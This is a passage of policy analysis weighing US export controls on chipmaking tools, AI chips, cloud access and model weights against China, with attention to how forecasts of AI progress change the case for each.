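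EUV machines are a good target for controls because only ASML makes them and China has no close substitute. Restricting them also affects every advanced chip China might make for itself, and sellers of finished chips can't track those. The case is weaker for older tools. Triolo notes that in 2022 BIS drew its line for advanced processors at 16 and 14 nanometres, when leading manufacturers were already at 7 and 5. Wider limits also give Chinese toolmakers more customers. *The Chip War with China Is Failing* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, cites a February 2026 analysis that found China's toolmaking industry more mature than had seemed plausible a few years earlier. If the contest lasts for decades, the growth of that industry could outweigh the delay from the controls.

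Worldwide licensing loses most of its support if the forecasts are wrong. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that in the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS aimed to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to places that met security conditions. BIS doesn't need a quota for Switzerland to prevent smuggling, because it can require licences for countries where diversion is likely, as it did for five of them in November 2026. ITIF's *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* (2025) calls for controls that strengthen the American chip industry, and quotas on friendly countries could have weakened it by sending buyers elsewhere. The foreign direct product rule also applies worldwide, but any serious limit on chips needs something like it, because otherwise Huawei could order its AI chips from Taiwan.

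Limits on chip sales justify a rule on remote access too, since a Chinese company can train the same model on rented chips as on its own. Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, argue that Washington can't claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes for China. But renting is easier to supervise than selling, because a cloud company can check its customers and cut them off, leaving them with no chips. If AGI is far off, licences with strict customer checks are easier to defend than a complete ban on remote access, and they would give the United States some of the revenue and leverage that Huang wants.

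The Diffusion Rule's control on model weights used a fixed threshold of 10^26 training operations. If algorithms improve about fourfold a year, as Dario Amodei estimated, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in January 2025 would take about 6 × 10^24 two years later. The control would therefore have protected a given ability only briefly, unless BIS kept lowering the threshold. Stronger security for models that have already shown dangerous hacking skills is much easier to justify, because testers can measure those skills before anyone decides how closely to guard the weights.
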